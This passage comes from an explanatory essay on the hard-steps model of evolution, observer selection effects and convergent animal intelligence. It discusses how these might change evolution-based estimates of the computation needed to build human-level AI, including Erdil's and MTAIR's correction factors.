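- **Lost lineages.** An innovation may have evolved several times, with only one lineage surviving. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organelles from bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired similar structures independently about 100 million years ago. There are only three known photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had gone extinct long ago, we would probably never have known.
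- **Pre-emption.** The first lineage to make an innovation may occupy the available niche and outcompete later attempts before they become efficient.
- **Changed conditions.** An innovation may destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which would now prevent life from starting as it first did.

These explanations do not change the 2021 likelihoods, which depend on when the transitions happened, not on whether each happened only once. But they make very long average waits less plausible, which supports a lower upper bound for the prior.

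Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested one form of the environmental explanation. They assumed that vertebrates could not colonize land until oxygen rose about 800 million years ago, and that intelligence could not evolve until vertebrates had colonized land, about 340 million years ago. These assumptions made fast rates much more probable, but over 60% of the posterior weight was still on rates that give less than a 1 in 10^12 chance of success, compared with 34% in the prior for two transitions.

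This test shows that late oxygen does not rule out extreme luck. It only partly answers Mills and colleagues, because it delays just the last two transitions, whereas they argue that the environment delayed every one. The 60% figure also depends on the same prior, which allows average waits of up to 10^10 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a better reply when they say that any rival model must explain why several separate transitions each took so long. Mills and colleagues explain well why humans appeared when they did, but their explanation for animals is disputed, and they acknowledge that they have not disproved the hard-steps model.

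### Catastrophes that undo earlier steps

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, drop Carter's assumption that evolution never loses a completed step. In their model, evolution moves from one stage to the next at a constant rate, but a catastrophe can send it back. They look only at the histories in which intelligence appears before the window closes.

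One version has six hard steps, each with an average wait of 1,000 habitable windows. Until life completes the third step, catastrophes that would destroy it strike an average of 100 times per window, or about every 52 million years if the window is 5.2 billion years. The second and third steps therefore each have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening before the next catastrophe. In the rare histories that succeed, the first three steps happen in quick succession and the rest are spread evenly over the remaining time, so the dates look like those of a planet with four hard steps rather than six.

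Steps that happen close together may therefore each have been hard. Watson had argued that at most one of three early transitions, including the origin of the genetic code, could have been a hard step, because all three happened within a few hundred million years. In the catastrophe model, all three could have been hard if life stayed fragile until it had completed them.

A similar effect could apply to recent evolution. Fewer catastrophes can wipe out all land vertebrates than can wipe out large-brained animals, and fewer still can wipe out all complex life. If life becomes more vulnerable as it becomes more complex, the steps should come faster and faster on planets where intelligent life evolves. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that the last 500 million years, which include the spread of animals, the move onto land, larger brains and language, might contain several hard steps. This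 weakens Hanson's conclusion that at most one hard step happened in the last 100 million years, and the argument from our early arrival in the human window.

Evolutionary dead ends have the same effect. If a lineage is likely to settle into a design that prevents the next step, that step has to happen quickly or not at all. For example, a simpler genetic code might have formed more easily but limited how complex life could become.

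Some researchers have proposed that catastrophes, rather than hard steps, delayed the evolution of intelligence. On this view, events such as gamma-ray bursts (intense flashes of radiation from space) repeatedly set life back until they became rare enough. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested a version with five fairly easy steps, which would have a 97% chance of producing intelligence in time if there were no catastrophes. They conclude that it fits Earth's history poorly. Gamma-ray bursts mainly affect life on land and in shallow water, so they don't explain why eukaryotes took more than a billion years to appear in the oceans. The fossil record also doesn't contain repeated cycles in which animals evolved larger and larger brains before dying out.

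### Algorithmic bottlenecks

Prokopenko and colleagues give a reason why two transitions might be hard. They define an algorithmic bottleneck as a transition that needs a code, something to interpret it, and a loop in which the code helps to produce or maintain its own interpreter. The genetic code meets this definition because genes specify the molecules that read genes. They argue that symbolic language does too, since it shapes the behaviour and shared conventions that people need to understand it. These are close to the two hard steps that Carter first suggested.

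Part of the difficulty is coordination. Suppose users of a new signal gain 4 units when they meet another user and nothing otherwise, while non-users always gain 3. Using the signal is better only if more than 75% of the population already uses it. If 60% use it, its use will tend to fall to zero, and if 80% do, it will tend to spread to everyone. Prokopenko and colleagues combine games like this, in which communication and cooperation depend on each other, and argue that only a narrow range of paths leads through both.

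They also argue that evolution may have to cross such a bottleneck early. A population that misses it may settle into a stable alternative, such as RNA-only chemistry or a rich system of animal calls, which makes a later crossing even less likely. An early date for the genetic code would then be poor evidence that the code evolved easily, as with the dead ends in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model.

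The work is a conjecture and does not estimate how improbable the transitions to the genetic code and language were. A transition that is unlikely in any one population can still be likely to happen somewhere if there are enough populations. For example, if each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance, a billion independent attempts would almost certainly produce a success. The argument gives forecasters a reason to take long waits for both transitions seriously, but not a basis for choosing a particular wait.

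### Evidence that would separate the models

A second independent origin of one of these transitions would be the most informative discovery. If another origin could have happened during a period of length τ, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−τ/β), which is about τ/β when the average wait β is much longer than τ. A wait 1,000 times longer would then make the discovery about 1,000 times less likely, so the likelihood would keep falling as β increases instead of levelling off. Examples would be complex cells from a separate lineage or life on Mars that began independently. Failing to find a second origin on Earth is much weaker evidence for hard steps, because we would also find none if the first origin pre-empted others or if the other lineages were lost.

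Earlier fossils would usually help less. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that finding eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would still not rule out average waits of more than a trillion years. Evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare, at least in their model without catastrophes or dead ends. Laboratory work could also help if researchers find an easy route through a transition that now seems to need a rare accident.

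Astronomers may be able to test the models by observing the atmospheres of other planets. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare. If life starts easily but photosynthesis that releases oxygen is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth, and few should have oxygen-rich air. Mills and colleagues expect all of Earth's past atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets, and suggest that a planet's age may determine which one it has.

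Red dwarfs, small stars that can last about a trillion years, offer another test of the hard-steps model. Life on their planets could have around 200 times as long to complete the transitions as life on Earth. With two hard steps, the extra time would multiply the chance of success by 200^2, or 40,000, and with four by 200^4, or 1.6 billion. If these planets were as suitable for life as Earth, we should expect to find ourselves on one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that some other factor makes these planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Evidence that they suit complex life would count against the model.

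| Model | Evidence that would support it | What it would mean for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Hard steps at constant rates | No easy routes through the transitions; few planets with oxygen-rich air; red dwarf planets unsuitable for complex life | Earth was very lucky, but the luck may have come before brains existed |
| Environmental windows | Each transition soon after its conditions were met; oxygen-rich air common on older planets | Earth's success may be typical, and the long delay says little about difficulty |
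| Hard steps with catastrophes or dead ends | Evidence that early or complex life was easy to destroy or divert | Recent evolution may contain more luck than its speed suggests |
| Algorithmic bottlenecks | Codes and their interpreters rarely emerging together in experiments or simulations | Language may have needed luck, by an unknown amount |

The correction to AI forecasts depends on when the improbable transitions occurred. Cotra's evolution anchor starts with the first nervous systems, so it needs no correction if the improbable part was the origin of life or of eukaryotes, which engineers don't have to repeat. The 2021 model can't be used to determine whether the improbable part came before or after the first nervous systems, because even in the version with four transitions, a single step covers the 1.2 billion years from sexual reproduction to language, including the origin of animals,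 neurons and large brains.

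## Testing whether the path from animal brains to human intelligence was improbable

Any luck that evolution needed after the first nervous systems appeared matters most to AI engineers. If that part of evolution succeeds on only one planet in a trillion, anyone repeating it blindly might need a trillion attempts.

SIA already favours an easy path from simple nervous systems to human intelligence, so the question matters most to forecasters who use SSA with a reference class of intelligent observers. They can look for abilities that evolved more than once and check whether humans appeared too soon for a hard step to be likely.

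### Clever animals on separate branches

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, can show how difficult an ability was to evolve. Observers would not necessarily find such repeats, like that of echolocation, on their planet.

Suppose a forecaster compares two hypotheses about how often animals with simple nervous systems evolve the ability to solve problems and use tools. Under the first, half of all planets with observers also have animals with this ability in a lineage separate from the observers' own. Under the second, only one such planet in a million does. Finding a separate lineage on Earth favours the first hypothesis by 500,000 to 1.

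Shulman and Bostrom give several examples. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was also an ancestor of earthworms, yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they use tools. Crows last shared an ancestor with us about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with us about 100 million years ago, use tools, have a sense of number, and can pass the mirror test, a common test of self-recognition.

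These cases count against a hard step between simple nervous systems and this level of learning, memory and tool use. They don't show that evolution has a general tendency to produce intelligence. The astronomer Frank Drake argued for such a tendency, claiming that brains had grown steadily in all kinds of animals. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, replies that any species' most extreme feature will seem to have grown steadily if you look back along its ancestry. The ancestry of elephants, for example, would show a trend towards trunks. In most lineages, brain size relative to body size has stayed roughly constant. Lineweaver is right about the trend, but the argument from convergence only requires that a few lineages evolved these abilities independently.

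### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Two lineages can behave alike because they inherited the same brain circuits, so biologists also compare how their brains develop. Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and for much of the twentieth century anatomists assumed that bird behaviour was mostly reflexive.

In the 1960s, the anatomist Harvey Karten found that part of the bird brain had circuits much like those of the mammalian neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

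*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025) tested these accounts by tracking how the circuits form. The researchers marked newly formed neurons in chick embryos at three stages of development, and compared gene activity in the cells of chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through three sets of neurons. The first receives it, the second combines it and the third sends the result elsewhere in the brain. But chicks and mice produce these neurons in a different order and in different regions. Their excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, also mature into different types, while their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, are much more alike. The researchers concluded that the circuits evolved separately and came to work in similar ways.

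Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes two related studies from the same year. One, from Heidelberg University, also found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different cell types. The other found that mice, chickens and humans share some of the DNA that influences how these brain regions develop, so birds and mammals probably inherited part of the system from a common ancestor. Specialists disagree about whether the results as a whole fit Puelles's account or Karten's better.

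The title of the Quanta article goes further than the experiments, which examined brain development and did not test planning or tool use. The experiments do show that this kind of circuit can develop without a layered neocortex. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told the magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. If evolution found two designs that work this well, good designs are probably not extremely rare, at least for animals that start with a vertebrate brain.

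### Luck in the common ancestor

Lineages that evolve an ability separately may still have inherited the part that was hard to evolve. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but all detect light with opsins, proteins that their common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure feature of the same ancestor might have been essential for intelligence and extraordinarily unlikely to evolve.

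Lineweaver makes this a general objection to using convergence as evidence. Animals that evolved eyes separately shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and have been apart for only about 500 million, roughly an eighth of their history. Evolution was modifying the same genes and body plans in each lineage, so he thinks the similar results are weak evidence of what would happen on another planet.

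The objection is stronger for aliens, which would not share this common ancestry, than for AI. Engineers can do without most of what the ancestor had, including its protein chemistry, but they might need its nervous system. Computer models of single neurons predict the behaviour of real ones quite well, though Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that the models may omit something important. If neurons evolved twice, as some biologists believe, then neurons probably weren't improbable, but the way the ancestor's neurons were connected still could have been.

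Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of luck that neither convergence nor timing can rule out. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one planet in a million starts with a design that can later support human-level intelligence. The first design to appear spreads everywhere and prevents others from evolving. Observers would then exist only on planets that started with a suitable design, and every clever animal they found would have inherited it. But the lucky feature would have to be something that a small worm could have, and engineers, unlike evolution, could abandon an unsuitable design.

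### Whether dinosaurs held intelligence back

Another objection is that relative brain size stagnated until an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago. The impact had to be large enough to kill the dinosaurs but small enough to spare the ancestors of today's clever animals. If intelligence depended on this accident, then crows, elephants and humans all benefited from the same luck, so the crows and elephants are weaker evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

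The fossils support only part of this account. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (2022), Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues scanned 34 mammal skulls from the 32 million years after the impact and compared them with earlier ones. Mammal brains had already grown relative to body size in several bursts during the age of the dinosaurs. In the first 10 million years after the impact, bodies grew faster than brains, so relative brain size fell. It then rose separately in several groups, including primates, carnivores, rodents and the group that contains whales. The researchers attribute this rise to growing competition as ecosystems filled up.

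Birds fit the objection better. *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution* (Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues, 2020) compared more than 2,000 living and extinct birds and dinosaurs, and found that early birds had relative brain sizes similar to those of dinosaurs. Major changes came soon after the end-Cretaceous extinction, when several groups of birds evolved smaller bodies without an equal reduction in brain size. Parrots and crows later reached the largest relative brain sizes among birds, parrots mainly by evolving smaller bodies, and crows by evolving larger bodies and brains, with the brain growing faster.

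These measurements are only a rough guide to intelligence. *Digitized endocasts and brains* points out that casts of the inside of a skull rarely record how the cortex was organised, so an animal's abilities could have changed without leaving a trace. Octopuses have no skull, and nobody knows whether their brains followed a similar course.

Even if the extinction of the dinosaurs was necessary for human intelligence to evolve, an engineer designing intelligence directly would not need a similar event. Someone who simulated evolution might need to stop one group of animals from occupying every niche, but could do that deliberately. This kind of luck could therefore make intelligence rare among planets without making it hard to design.

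### The remaining distance to human intelligence

Shulman concludes that the evidence from clever animals leaves three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist. The common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain design. Or there may be a hard step between humans and animals such as crows, octopuses and monkeys.

Animal intelligence, however impressive, may not extend to human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat every human at chess but use methods that are hard to adapt to other tasks. Lineweaver's example is the dolphin family, which had evolved large brains by about 20 million years ago but has not built radio telescopes. He acknowledges that an animal that lives under water and has no hands may be unable to build one, or uninterested in doing so. The dolphin's history therefore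 supports the claim that a large brain is not enough for technology better than it supports the claim that some further mental step is improbable.

Mills and colleagues cite a comparative review that found no higher mental ability in humans without a precursor in other animals. This makes it less likely that human intelligence required a completely new mechanism. But a precursor can be far from the finished ability, and the last improvements might have been the hard ones.

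Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, we should see independent examples on different continents. Pre-emption could explain why we don't, since humans have caused many extinctions, perhaps including that of the Neanderthals, and now occupy the niche that another toolmaker would need. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-level intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins or other primates before humans eliminated their competitors.

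We should expect to be the only technological species even without such interference. Suppose a new lineage reaches human-level intelligence every 10 million years on average. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance that another lineage would have reached it in that time is about 3%. If a lineage on another continent had reached it earlier, that lineage would probably have spread, and its members would be the ones studying this question instead of us. The absence of a second technological species is therefore weak evidence that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve, and the date when the first one appeared is more informative.

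### Kosoy's easy and hard modules

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, describes how human evolution could have included a hard step near the end, even though its speed might seem to rule one out. Kosoy suspects that finding a program with general intelligence is computationally intractable, like the hardest search problems in computer science. If so, evolution produced human intelligence on Earth only because there were a vast number of planets where it could have happened.

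Kosoy divides human intelligence into two modules. Natural selection can improve the easy module gradually. The hard module is so complex that it can appear only by extraordinary luck. The sequence is as follows:

1. An early version of the easy module evolves alongside a rough substitute for the hard one, which works only on a narrow range of problems.
2. The hard module appears by chance in an ape-like ancestor and replaces the substitute.
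3. Selection then quickly improves the easy module, because it can now do much more.

If Kosoy is right, the change from ape to human would look fast and gradual in the fossil record, even though it depended on an event that almost never happens. Engineers would then have to copy the hard module from the human brain, because they could not expect to find another by searching.

The argument for intractability is mostly by analogy. Problems that are intractable in general can still be easy at the sizes that matter, and Kosoy concedes that human-level intelligence might be achievable with realistic resources. Language models have also acquired a wide range of abilities through gradual training, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no gradual process can find the hard module. A defender could reply that the models learned from text written by people who already had the module.

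Kosoy's account of the timing is useful even to someone who rejects the claim about intractability, because it shows that rapid improvement after a breakthrough is weak evidence of how improbable the breakthrough was. Kosoy says the model would be undermined by evidence that something else the breakthrough required had evolved only shortly before it. The best candidate Kosoy found was hands, which evolved about 100 million years ago. Kosoy assumes that trees will survive for another 600 million years and judges the ratio too large to rule out a hard step. In a later note, Kosoy described the essay's treatment of selection effects as badly oversimplified.

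### One hard step or none

Shulman and Bostrom use the hard-steps model to infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If there were four hard steps in total and the last was very recent, the chance that any of the other three also occurred in the past 6 million years is about 0.4%, compared with 7% for the past 100 million years.

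Ege Erdil argues that the change from ape to human was too quick to have been a hard step. If hard steps typically came only a few million years apart, Carter's model implies that Earth's habitable time should be nearly over, but Earth probably has around a billion habitable years left.

This argument assumes that the wait began around the time of the chimpanzee split. But that date matters mainly because chimpanzees are our closest surviving relatives. If Neanderthals had survived, the same reasoning could put the start of the wait about 600,000 years ago. The relevant wait began when the last precondition for the step was met. If the step required only a mammal's brain, it could have happened at any time in the past 200 million years, and whichever animal it happened in would probably still have had close relatives.

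Carter's formula shows how much this matters. If one hard step remained when the preconditions were met *a* million years ago, and *R* million years of the habitable window are left, the chance of arriving at least this early is:

*a* / (*a* + *R*)

With a billion years remaining, the chance of arriving within 6 million years of the preconditions is 6/1,006, or about 0.6%. The chance of arriving within 300 million years is 300/1,300, or about 23%. The table also includes a longer future of 1.8 billion years, near the upper end of recent climate estimates.

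| Last precondition | Approximate age (million years) | Chance of arriving this early, 1 billion years left | Chance of arriving this early, 1.8 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ape like our common ancestor with chimpanzees | 6 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| The first great apes | 16 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| The extinction of the dinosaurs | 66 | 6% | 4% |
| Hands | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| Early mammals | 200 | 17% | 10% |
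| The common ancestor of birds and mammals | 300 | 23% | 14% |
| The first brains | 560 | 36% | 24% |

These percentages are the probability of the date, assuming there was a hard step. To estimate the probability that there was a hard step, a forecaster has to compare that hypothesis with an alternative, such as an easy transition that was certain to finish in the time it took. Assuming a billion years left, a forecaster who starts at even odds between the two would lower the probability of a hard step to about 0.6% if the last precondition was the ape ancestor, 14% if it was early mammals and 26% if it was the first brains.

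**If the last precondition was an ape,** Erdil is probably right. Engineers who built the equivalent of an ape's brain could then expect to reach human-level intelligence through ordinary improvements. Shulman points out that there might be little warning between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI.

**If early mammals were enough,** a hard step is less likely than not on these assumptions, but still plausible. An easy transition would also need an explanation for the delay. If the average wait were 10 million years, the transition would take 200 million years only about twice in a billion attempts, unless something such as competition from dinosaurs held it back.

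If the first brains were enough, the date humans arrived is only weak evidence against a hard step. Counting from when there was enough oxygen for humans, about 400 million years ago, only lowers the chance of humans arriving this early from 36% to 29%.

The calculation assumes that the preconditions, once met, last until the window closes. Catastrophes would make early success more typical, as in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model. If catastrophes destroyed the preconditions every 100 million years on average, about 6% of successful cases would fall within the first 6 million years, ten times the figure in the table. If a precondition typically lasted only 5 million years, the share would be about 70%. Such a short lifespan seems unlikely for apes in general, since several species of great ape have survived to the present, but it could apply to a trait that only a few short-lived hominin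 species had.

The evidence from clever animals also limits which preconditions a forecaster can choose. Someone who says dolphins lack technology because they lack hands has made hands a precondition, and so must start the clock no more than about 100 million years ago. Someone who thinks the dinosaurs first had to die out must start it no more than 66 million years ago. Both choices make a hard step after that point less likely. A forecaster who instead starts the clock at the first brains has to accept that the ancestors of octopuses, crows, elephants and dolphins also met the preconditions for hundreds of millions of years without taking the step, as one would expect if it was hard.

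## Correcting the computation estimate for selection effects

Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is too low as an upper bound if evolution fails on most planets. Erdil proposed dividing the estimate by the probability of success. If *C* is the computation in one planet's history, and *p* is the chance that this much computation produces general intelligence, blind repetition takes an average of 1/*p* attempts. The bound then becomes:

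*C*/*p*

If *p* is 1, the bound stays at 10^41 FLOP. If one planet in a million succeeds, it rises to 10^47, and if one in 10^20 does, it rises to 10^61.

Estimates of evolution's search can easily overlook other planets. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of Eric Baum, who estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and argued that this was far too few for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Baum considered only one planet, but a search across a vast number of planets would have involved many more creatures.

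The formula puts no lower limit on *p*. A forecaster who rejects SIA can at most treat our existence as evidence against values so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. If the universe has 10^22 suitable planets, *p* is unlikely to be far below 10^-22, which keeps the bound to around 10^63 FLOP. In an infinite universe, observers exist for any *p* above zero. Erdil worried that this could make the whole estimate worthless.

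### Many short runs or one long run

One reply is that *C*/*p* overestimates how much extra computation low odds require. Ahuja and Schmidt credit this reply to John Schulman, who argued that running *N* separate computations and selecting one is much less useful than running a single computation *N* times as long. The single long run can build on what it has already found instead of starting over.

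Cancer follows the same pattern. The mathematics of hard steps first appeared in 1953 as a model of cancer, in which a single cell has to accumulate several rare mutations (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*). Human cancers typically need six or seven mutations. For a cancer that needs six, doubling the number of cells doubles the chance that it appears by a given age, but doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64.

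If evolution needs *n* hard steps, its chance of success likewise grows as *T*^*n* while the time *T* is short compared with the average waits. To make up for a small *p*, a programmer can therefore run one simulated planet for longer, by a factor of about:

(1/*p*)^(1/*n*)

With six steps and a probability *p* of 10^-20 that a single run completes them all, one simulation would have to run about 2,000 times as long, whereas separate runs would require 10^20 attempts. The longer run is possible because a simulated planet doesn't have an ageing Sun.

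The saving disappears if there is only one hard step, because simulating a thousand planets for a billion years then has the same chance of success as simulating one planet for a trillion. A longer run may be useless if success depends on luck at the beginning. For example, the first nervous system to spread might prevent better designs from evolving, and the programmer would then have to start again. But a programmer who could recognise each completed step wouldn't need a long run. They could simulate many planets side by side and, whenever one completed a step, copy its animals to all the others. On average, this would use the same total computation as the single long run.

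Erdil agreed that dividing by *p* was too pessimistic, but argued that if *p* can be arbitrarily small, any correction that keeps growing as *p* falls can be arbitrarily large, even if it grows very slowly. This is true, but the rate of growth matters in practice. If *p* were 10^-1000, a correction equal to the base-10 logarithm of 1/*p* would add only three orders of magnitude. The formula for six hard steps would add 167, so a forecaster who uses it needs some evidence about *p*.

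### The model of expanding civilizations

Erdil took his evidence from the model that Hanson and colleagues built to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. Most stars will last longer than the Sun. If intelligence needs several hard steps, planets that stay habitable longer should produce most civilizations, and most of those should appear long after today. With six steps, humans would be among the earliest 11% of civilizations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans would be among the earliest 1%.

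Hanson and colleagues explain this by supposing that some civilizations expand through space at high speed, and that no new civilization like ours can arise in the regions they control. Once they have filled the universe, no more civilizations like ours can appear, so observers who see an empty sky must have appeared early.

The model has three parameters:

- **The power.** The chance that an expanding civilization has started in a given region grows as time to the power *n*. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible.
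- **The rate.** They set this by treating the present as a typical date for an expanding civilization to begin.
- **The speed.** Slowly expanding civilizations would fill large, visible areas of our sky. Fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers get to see them coming. Since we see none, Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

With these settings, about one expanding civilization arises per million galaxies.

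Erdil converted this into a value for *p*. He took the typical distance between expanding civilizations to be about a billion light years, and estimated that a cube of that width contains 10^20 planets. Each planet would have about a 1 in 10^20 chance of producing an expanding civilization in 10 billion years. With ten hard steps, giving evolution 100 times as long would raise that chance to roughly even, so the correction would be only two orders of magnitude. For *n* steps, it is about 20/*n* orders of magnitude.

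Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil concluded the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, based on an estimate of about six hard steps, with a plausible range of three to twelve. The formula gives a correction of 3.3 orders of magnitude for six steps, 6.7 for three and 1.7 for twelve.

Erdil argues that the change from ape to human was too quick to have been a hard step. If so, the computation estimate might need no correction. The argument assumes that all the relevant abilities evolved in the last 10 million years. But Cotra's estimate starts with the first neurons, so leaving it uncorrected also requires that the path from simple nervous systems to apes was easy.

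### How far the range depends on the model

Erdil's number of planets looks much too high. Hanson and colleagues assume an average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, so a million galaxies would contain about 10^14 stars. Even with ten planets per star, those galaxies would have 100,000 times fewer planets than Erdil used. The table shows how many orders of magnitude the formula adds with his figure and with one planet per star.

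| Hard steps | One civilization per 10^20 planets | One civilization per 10^14 planets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The correction is larger when there are fewer hard steps. If land plants can survive for as long as Graham and colleagues think they may, the estimate for Earth is two or three hard steps. The six steps in the model describe whole regions of space, with planets of many ages, rather than Earth alone. They can include steps that happened before Earth formed or that humanity has yet to take.

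A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all the steps are about equally hard, which gives the smallest correction for any value of *p*. Suppose a planet has a 1 in 10^20 chance of completing six hard steps within its habitable window. If the steps are equally hard, completing all six in one continuous run takes about 4,300 windows on average. If five of the steps take ten windows each on average, the sixth must take about 1.4 × 10^12, and the correction is 12 orders of magnitude. In Carter's model, the dates of the steps on Earth would look much the same in both cases. The correction could therefore exceed six orders of magnitude, even if Hanson and colleagues are right about how rare expanding civilizations are.

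Their estimate of that rarity also depends on their explanation for our early arrival. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) uses a simpler model in which each galaxy has a constant chance per year of starting an expansion. Kipping leaves out hard steps, noting that Mills and colleagues have challenged them. If expansions can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and proceed at a tenth of the speed of light, they would have filled over 99.9% of the universe by now even if only one star in 10^16 had started one.

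This is a reason to think that expanding civilizations are rarer than that, but it doesn't show how much rarer. An empty sky would be just as likely if the true figure were one star in 10^1000. Hanson and colleagues avoid such tiny values because they need expanding civilizations to be common enough to set the deadline. Their argument is much weaker if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support complex life, because then humans are not early. They reply that such planets would have to be almost entirely uninhabitable, even for life that evolved very differently from ours.

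The model could also err in the other direction because it counts only civilizations that expand. If a thousand stay quiet for every one that expands, intelligence is a thousand times more common than the model implies. With six equally hard steps, this lowers the correction by half an order of magnitude.

### Which luck an engineer has to repeat

Both models cover everything needed to turn lifeless matter into an expanding civilization, but engineers have to repeat much less. Shulman and Bostrom argue that only the problems engineers can't easily bypass should count. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy, although evolving them may have been a large part of what natural selection did. Engineers also don't have to repeat the origin of life or any luck in Earth's geology or the arrangement of the Solar System.

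Engineers can also copy what evolution produced. Even if the first neuron was a rare accident, a programmer can start with a model of one, as long as the model leaves out nothing essential.

Suppose the chance of intelligence on a suitable planet is 1 in 10^20. Life begins on one planet in 10^12, complex cells evolve on one in 100,000 of those, and one in 1,000 planets with simple nervous systems produces general intelligence. Someone who starts with simple nervous systems needs about 1,000 attempts to produce general intelligence. The bound is then 10^44 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude lower than if the estimate also included the odds of the first two steps.

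However, some developments before the first neuron are relevant. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Baum argued that genomes were already organised in a way that makes evolutionary search more effective, which is useful for AI. If that organisation arose by luck, someone running an evolutionary algorithm would need to copy it or find a substitute, but developers who train a neural network by adjusting its parameters directly would not.

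### How the MTAIR model handles luck

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built a forecasting model that includes a correction of this kind. It estimates the computation needed to evolve human-level AI as:

(brain computation + environment computation) × luck factor / speed-up factor

The speed-up factor covers the advantages engineers have over natural selection, such as smaller populations and shorter tests. The luck factor is 1 if there was no hard step between the first neurons and humans. If there was one, the factor is roughly the number of Earth-like planets that evolve animals as intelligent as Precambrian jellyfish for each planet that evolves technological intelligence. The luck factor excludes luck in the origin of life and of complex cells because it starts from jellyfish.

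MTAIR also describes the factor as a ratio of times, the average time evolution would take with no time limit divided by the time it took on Earth. The two definitions roughly agree for one hard step but not for several. If two steps each take 100 habitable windows on average, only one planet in 20,000 completes both within its habitable window, but a single long run completes both in 200 windows on average. The ratio of times is the better measure for a programmer who can keep a simulation running.

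The luck factor also stays at 1 if the hard step depended on something unusual about Earth's environment. That kind of luck supports what MTAIR calls the hard paths hypothesis, that few environments straightforwardly select for general intelligence. If that hypothesis is true, developers could have enough computation but still lack a suitable environment or set of training data.

Any hard step after the first neurons evolved would make the hypothesis more likely. Evidence that intelligence can develop only in a body that interacts with its surroundings, or only through a carefully ordered series of tasks, would also make it more likely. MTAIR also treats the human brain as evidence. If it is mostly a scaled-up primate brain, a hard step late in the evolution of human intelligence is less likely.

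The hypothesis affects MTAIR's forecasts for current deep learning and for simulated evolution, because both need suitable data or environments. It makes sense to keep environmental luck separate from computation, since a longer run may achieve nothing in an environment that never rewards intelligence. But a forecaster shouldn't count the same luck in full twice, once as extra computation and again as a missing environment.

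### Calculating a correction

The correction applies only to estimates that assume someone reruns evolution. Cotra's framework also includes estimates based on the size of the human brain, the information in the genome and the computation a person's brain performs while growing up. Dividing these by *p* would be a mistake, because they assume that developers train a model without rerunning evolution. If evolution was lucky to find the brain's inborn design, that would still be a reason to doubt that a childhood's worth of computation is enough to train the model.

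Another mistake is to base *p* on how few of Earth's species became intelligent, because Cotra's total already includes the computation of worms, insects and other animals that didn't. The correction accounts for planets where no species became intelligent.

A forecaster can calculate the correction as follows:

1. Divide confidence among the theories of selection effects. SIA favours a small correction, while SSA with a reference class of intelligent observers allows a much larger one.
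2. Decide where the developers start. Leave out any luck that came earlier, and any that they can bypass or copy.
3. Estimate the probability that a hard step remains, using the evidence from clever animals and from the date humans appeared.
4. Choose a range for the average wait, and compare it with the period that the computation estimate covers. If there are several hard steps, add their waits together.
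5. Give the result as a range of values with probabilities.

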